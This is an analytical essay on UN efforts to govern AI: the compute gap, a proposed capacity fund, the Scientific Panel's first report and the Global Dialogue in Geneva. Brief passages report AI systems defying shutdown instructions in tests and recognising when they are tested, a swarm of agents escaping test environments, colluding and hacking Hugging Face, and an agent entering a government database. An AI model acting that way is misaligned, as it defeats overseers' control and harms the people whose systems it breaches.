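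"Idiot savant" works better as a description of uneven ability. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, but this is much harder where success is a matter of judgment. This gives some support, for now, to Gill's conclusion at Lehigh that human judgment remains essential. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so he would be unwise to treat the gap as permanent. His worry about jobs doesn't depend on the gap, since an employer can replace a worker with a system that lacks understanding.

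### How unequal is access to computing power?

Gill supports his case for sharing AI with figures on who has computing power. In New Delhi he said that all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) in 2025, while one mid-level Chinese university had 1,200 and Meta had 600,000. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. At Lehigh he said that the United States and China had 90% of the world's computing capacity, and that Africa had less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity.

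The 90% figure is about right for AI computing. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in a sample of large AI clusters and China about 15%. The Meta figure matches a forecast that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made in January 2024 for the end of that year, with computing power counted in equivalents of one Nvidia chip model. By 2026 it was out of date and probably too low.

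The African and Chinese GPU counts are less well supported, because ThePrint gives no source for them. The African count can't be true of all GPUs, since ordinary gaming computers contain them, so Gill presumably meant data-centre chips. Even if Africa had ten times as many as he said, Meta alone would still have had 60 times as many as the whole continent.

Shyam Saran, the former Indian foreign secretary who moderated the lecture, questioned the point of such comparisons. He told ThePrint that it was irrational to measure India's $4 trillion economy against the $27 trillion US economy, and that India should use its strength, data. Gill's proposals follow much the same logic.

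### Adapting AI instead of building it from scratch

Gill wants poorer countries to adapt existing AI models to local needs, starting with data in local languages. He doesn't expect them to build rivals to ChatGPT. A model trained on little Wolof or Amharic will work badly for people who speak those languages, and foreign companies may have little commercial reason to fix that.

Gill wants the models themselves to be fairly small and open, so that anyone can download and modify them. He told ANI that the most relevant models were those with 50 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and contrasted them with models of "thousands of billions". At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with a few GPUs that a university or ministry could run. Sharing models would also save electricity. "There's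 no need to develop the same model fifty times over", he told NDTV.

To put such models to use, he wants countries to share their experience of digital public infrastructure (common systems, such as digital identity and payments, that governments and companies can build services on). India is his usual example. He also wants a network of training centres where countries pool data, courses and examples of what has worked. India and 14 other countries were leading that effort in February 2026, he told ANI. By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Countries that nominate a centre do not necessarily give the network new money.

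This is a sensible way to spread the use of AI. It does much less about concentrated power, which he puts near the top of his list of dangers. Countries that adapt open models still depend on the few developers, mostly Chinese and American, who release them. If a developer stops releasing models, these countries can keep the versions they have, but they would fall behind.

### A fund of up to $3 billion

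Guterres set out the proposed fund in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, a July 2025 report to the UN General Assembly. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would give priority to the lowest tier, where private investors see little prospect of a return. It would pay for a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models, as well as a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

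Gill speaks of up to $3 billion for the 80 to 90 countries most at risk of being left behind, which averages $33 million to $38 million per country. The report proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to be spent over two to four years. Even $3 billion would give each country roughly $8 million to $19 million a year, and $1 billion would give each only $11 million to $13 million in total.

If a data-centre GPU costs about $30,000, a country that spent its whole $33 million to $38 million on chips could buy 1,100 to 1,250 of them, about as many as Gill's mid-level Chinese university has. That would leave nothing for electricity, staff or training. The money could make a real difference to a ministry with no AI specialists, but it won't close the computing gap.

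The $3 billion is also small compared with what others plan to spend. The European Union announced €200 billion of investment in AI in early 2025, more than 60 times as much. Gill said that $3 billion was less than 1% of what one country spent on AI infrastructure in a year. Guterres said it was less than 1% of the annual revenue of "a single tech company", according to UN News (2026). That is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year, such as Amazon, Apple and Alphabet.

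Not all of the larger announcements are firm, and they leave gaps. An African summit resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund. The best argument for a global fund is that even if the African one covered every country on the continent, the 48 vulnerable states elsewhere counted in the UN report might get nothing.

The UN still has to find the money. Contributions would be voluntary, mainly from governments and foundations. The report also suggests that technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion that way would require $6 trillion to $30 trillion in transactions. The precedent it cites, a charge on airline tickets for global health, has raised just over $2.5 billion since 2006, but that was a tax that airlines had to collect.

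There is no sign that anyone has paid into the fund. The UN's *Objective 5.9* progress page lists the delivery of the financing report as the completed milestone. After delivering it, Guterres told governments that he would "soon begin consultations" on setting up the fund, according to the UN's text of his speech. In February 2026 he named $3 billion as the target. In July, a year after the report, he said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations, according to The Eastleigh Voice, which mentioned no pledges. A donor may have promised money privately, but the UN was still working out what form the fund would take.

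### Are communities still left out?

At the Hyderabad conference, Gill heard a broader objection from Osama Manzar, founder of the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian organization that works on digital access. Manzar said that Gill championed communities in every talk, but that discussions and forums continued to leave them out. He also said that AI was developing from the top down and that companies treated people as consumers. He asked how the Global Digital Compact could help communities demand accountability from technology providers.

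Gill agreed that combining global coordination with community-led work was "a critical issue", and described his office's efforts. It had brought in the UN's regional commissions and its 130 resident coordinators, who lead the UN's work in individual countries. It was also building an AI tool to help them prepare projects with local groups, and had worked with the UN's agency for cities on an alliance of mayors. He also mentioned annual meetings for open-source developers and for people who build digital public infrastructure, and more than 1,000 endorsements of the Compact's principles. He said all this would keep the Compact from being an "abstract, global top-down framework".

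Most of these are ways for the UN to reach down to communities. They may improve local projects, but Manzar had asked how communities could hold companies to account, and a mayors' alliance or an endorsement doesn't let a village challenge a technology provider. The proposed fund's design has a similar weakness. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the beneficiaries would sit on its steering committee, while civil society would give input through an advisory group.

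Gill had answered more directly earlier in the session, when asked about misinformation. He said accountability for platforms "can only come through national law" or similar decisions by national governments. On that view, a community with a complaint against an AI company has to persuade its own government to act, and the Compact does not oblige the government to listen.

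## What have the UN's AI panel and dialogue achieved, and who opposes them?

In February 2026, just after the Scientific Panel's members took office, Gill told the development news site Devex that there had been only "ad hoc work" on anticipating problems such as job losses (Cheney, 2026, *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*). He expected the Panel to report more systematically on "what's coming around the corner" and on where AI could do the most good.

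Guterres also wanted it to calm the debate. On 20 February he opened a session in New Delhi on science and AI governance, which Gill moderated. Guterres summed up the aim as "Less hype, less fear", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). When the United Nations advertised the Global Dialogue, it promised every country "a seat at the table of AI".

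### Why the evidence arrives late

In New Delhi, Gill described a loop in which science informs policy and policy raises new questions for science. One of his speakers, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and Panel member, said the loop is slow because studies involving people take months and policy discussions start only after the studies appear. For example, researchers had many anecdotes about chatbots harming people's mental health but were only beginning to publish proper studies. Bengio added that AI scientists disagree with each other more than climate scientists do.

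Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, said that during the COVID-19 pandemic her colleagues had to review a couple of hundred publications a day. Some of their advice suited rich countries and not poor ones. She thought governments sometimes have to act before the evidence is in, but should change course once it arrives.

Balaraman Ravindran, another Panel member, said that most accounts of AI's social effects come from the West, so India doesn't know how AI is affecting its own children. His own study of students found that those who used AI more benefited more, but he couldn't tell whether using AI caused the benefit or the benefit led them to use it more.

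### The vote on the Panel's members

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members that month by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States requested the vote; the Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without one less than six months earlier. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

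This objection is wrong about the Panel, whose members can only write reports. It makes more sense as a worry about what might come later.

Paraguay also voted no, but the UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from it. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said this person helped run a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Tunisia also abstained. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

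The 117 votes came from about 61% of the UN's members, and 72 countries cast no vote. Few governments were willing to oppose the Panel, but that is a little less than universal support. Its supporters also wanted different things from it. China asked the Panel's members to treat capacity building as a "core issue", while the United Kingdom asked them to publish rules on how they use evidence and handle disagreements.

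### What the first report found

The Panel's members began their terms on 12 February and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months later. Much of the report supports Gill's concerns about unequal power. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies produced 91% of the total. As an example of the language problem, the Panel reported that machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

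The Panel was more cautious than Gill about jobs. It cited American data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It concluded that current research does not settle how AI affects work. Gill may be right that some sectors will lose jobs, but the Panel's evidence doesn't make that certain.

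On loss of control, by contrast, the Panel was more worried than Gill is. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models were getting better at recognising when someone was testing them. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

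The members also explained that outsiders know so little because AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share. The Panel has no power to demand more, so its next report will have the same problem.

The first report has other limits, several of which the members listed themselves:

- They could not say whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for whole economies.
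- They did not know how much AI really helps terrorists and other non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons.
- They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary pledges, and found little evidence on which of them work.

Some of the findings were soon out of date. The Panel cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. METR's November figure was already shorter, at about 3.6 months. A yearly report on AI will often be outdated by the time governments discuss it.

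The Panel's independence from the UN is also less clear than its independence from governments. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Yet the members started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. They called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and described the existing venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". This judgment about institutions may well be correct, but it favours the one that created the Panel.

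### Who came to Geneva, and what they settled

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* says more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

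Even on the lower count, attendance in Geneva is the best evidence for Gill's claim that the UN includes countries other forums leave out. If the 163 delegations all came from member states, only 30 members were absent, so the Geneva meeting must have included at least 88 of the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives the Advisory Body counted.

The organisers had spent six months on consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) noted in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. Gill's priorities are close to those of the governments, as one would expect of a UN official, so his agenda does not simply reflect what the world wants.

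The sessions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. In his opening speech, Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI, including on "killer robots", as Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported, although military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate. He proposed a child safety pledge and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. Hickok and colleagues also list an environmental transparency initiative and a capacity-building network among his announcements.

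None of this was binding. In their summary, the co-chairs recorded broad agreement on closing the AI divide, protecting human rights and children, and investing more in computing power, data and skills. Governments have agreed on most of these aims before. The harder questions, such as who should pay and what a company must do when its model proves dangerous, remained unresolved.

Opinions differed on how much that mattered. At a private discussion among officials and experts later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers, several people were cautiously optimistic. More than one thought developing countries had gained their first real chance to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear. The Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

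### AI reaches the Security Council

Two months after Geneva, national leaders spoke in the General Assembly during the UN's high-level week. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, up from five delegations that mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Days before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In February, Gill had ranked the danger of runaway AI below the loss of human connection.

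Events had strengthened Guterres's case. In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Scientific Panel described the incident in a brief on AI agents, published just as the General Assembly opened.

That brief is a fair test of the early warning Gill had promised. It came about two months after the hack, too late to warn anyone about it. But the Panel had written on 1 July that groups of agents might collude, and it returned to the subject without waiting a year. The July report had listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely topics for briefs, so the members seem able to change their plans when something goes wrong.

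On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

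The move to the Council could matter a great deal because the Council, unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, can make decisions that bind every member state. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the leading models, both have vetoes there. The September meeting was only a briefing, and the two governments took opposite positions. Outside the Council, however, they reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation counted among the week's main developments.

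### Washington's objection

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is a more precise version of the February objection. The United States will talk, but it does not want the talks to produce an authority above national governments. It took part in Geneva, although Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent. It still conveyed its reservations by sending a senior adviser from the White House science office when other countries sent ministers. The adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty.

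Washington has meanwhile been building its own coalitions. In June it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI, as Tanner and colleagues report. Ten new partners also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. They included Costa Rica, which had helped lead the UN negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Geneva meeting, so these governments evidently don't think they have to choose between the UN's efforts and Washington's.

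Gill replied in the Devex interview that governance is "not only a brake on risk" and can speed up useful applications if it is proactive and led by science. He also said he hoped "many more countries" would lead on some aspect of AI. His first point is a response to the charge that the UN wants to stifle technology, but not to the objection about sovereignty, since a government can believe that good rules help innovation and still want to write them itself.

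His second argument amounts to a case for carrying on without American leadership. That is feasible for training officials or collecting data in neglected languages, but much less promising for anything that depends on American companies.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in New Delhi that people often fight over solutions because they lack a common understanding of the problem. Gill shares this view, and a scientific panel can help build that understanding. But a better report won't end the dispute with Washington, because the US government's main complaint is about who should decide.

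### Can talks restrain companies?

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, object from the opposite side. They welcome the Dialogue's openness but argue that the UN lacks the authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They also argue that another place to describe AI's harms adds little, because researchers and civil society groups have documented many of them for years. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosures by AI companies and "enforceable red lines".

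They also question an assumption behind Gill's programme, that more access to AI is good in itself and that having little of it is mainly a deficit. They say that putting opportunities and access ahead of safety hides the question of who profits when a brittle and risky technology spreads. Gill himself complains about concentrated profits, but his plan to spread AI through training centres and open models assumes that most countries need more of it.

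Gill has largely conceded the point about enforcement, since he leaves platform accountability to national law. He told Devex that such laws are sometimes missing, and that one of his goals for 2026 was to learn from companies how they apply AI governance day to day. This could produce practical knowledge that diplomats lack, but it could also make the companies' own practices the starting point for the rules where no law exists.

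The critics' most useful proposals are modest. They suggest that the Dialogue give regulators and civil society groups tools such as public procurement standards, disclosure requirements for models, and incident reporting systems. A government could adopt any of these under its own law, without giving the UN new powers. But red lines enforced by the UN would need the consent of the governments that object most.

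### Are there too many forums?

The Dialogue was one of several international meetings on AI that summer. G7 leaders had met AI executives in France three weeks earlier. In Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union ran its AI for Good summit and helped organise the WSIS Forum in the same week as the Dialogue. It had also just launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and the chief executives of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. So the UN's own agencies add to the duplication, and China is building an alternative to the UN process even though it supports that process.

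The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups, told the Dialogue it felt "a bit uneasy" about the rush to design new structures for AI (APC, 2026). Its speaker said governments were still working on getting digital governance right and should learn from existing forums such as the Internet Governance Forum.

Gill admitted to Devex that so many simultaneous conversations mean fragmentation, but he didn't propose merging them. He said the forums may look messy, though some can act as bridges for developing countries that do not want to miss another industrial revolution. He also said that AI governance had moved towards a "member state-owned approach", in which different countries lead on different parts.

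A division of labour like this would work if somebody connected the parts. A session at the Dialogue in Geneva, called "Dialogue of Dialogues", was an attempt to do that. Fragmentation mainly hurts the countries Gill wants to help, because a small government may have a single diplomat for all the meetings, while a large one can send specialists to each.

### A more direct way to slow AI down

On 28 July, three weeks after the Geneva meeting, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

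The letter is addressed to the US government, which could restrain several of the leading developers because they are American. The UN bodies have no such authority and no mandate to slow anything down. The employees also chose a much narrower subject than the seven on the Dialogue's list, and a narrow agreement is easier to negotiate and check. September's deal on AI incidents suggests that the US and China can reach one.

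This route is weak because it depends entirely on the United States, which would have to accept limits on its own companies and then persuade China to join. Most other countries would have little say in an agreement that affected them all, which is the situation Gill objects to. But the two approaches can coexist, since a few governments could negotiate the pace of development while the Panel gave the rest independent evidence on whether the limits were adequate.

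### No successor to Guterres yet

Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026, and the Security Council had not agreed on a successor by 4 December. Its tenth secret straw poll, on 30 November, produced no winner, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade body, led with 11 votes for and 4 against, but two of the votes against came from permanent members, any of which can block a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had 8 votes for and 5 against, only one of those 5 from a permanent member. The US ambassador said the Council might have to make "contingency plans", and some diplomats speculated that an under-secretary-general could run the UN as a caretaker.

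Until the Council decides, nobody can say whether Gill will keep his job. His office is more secure because it also rests on General Assembly decisions, though American funding cuts have hit the whole UN hard. The Panel's members will serve until February 2029 whoever takes over. The New York session of the Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact both fall in May 2027. Even a Secretary-General who started on 1 January would have only about four months to choose an envoy and prepare for both.
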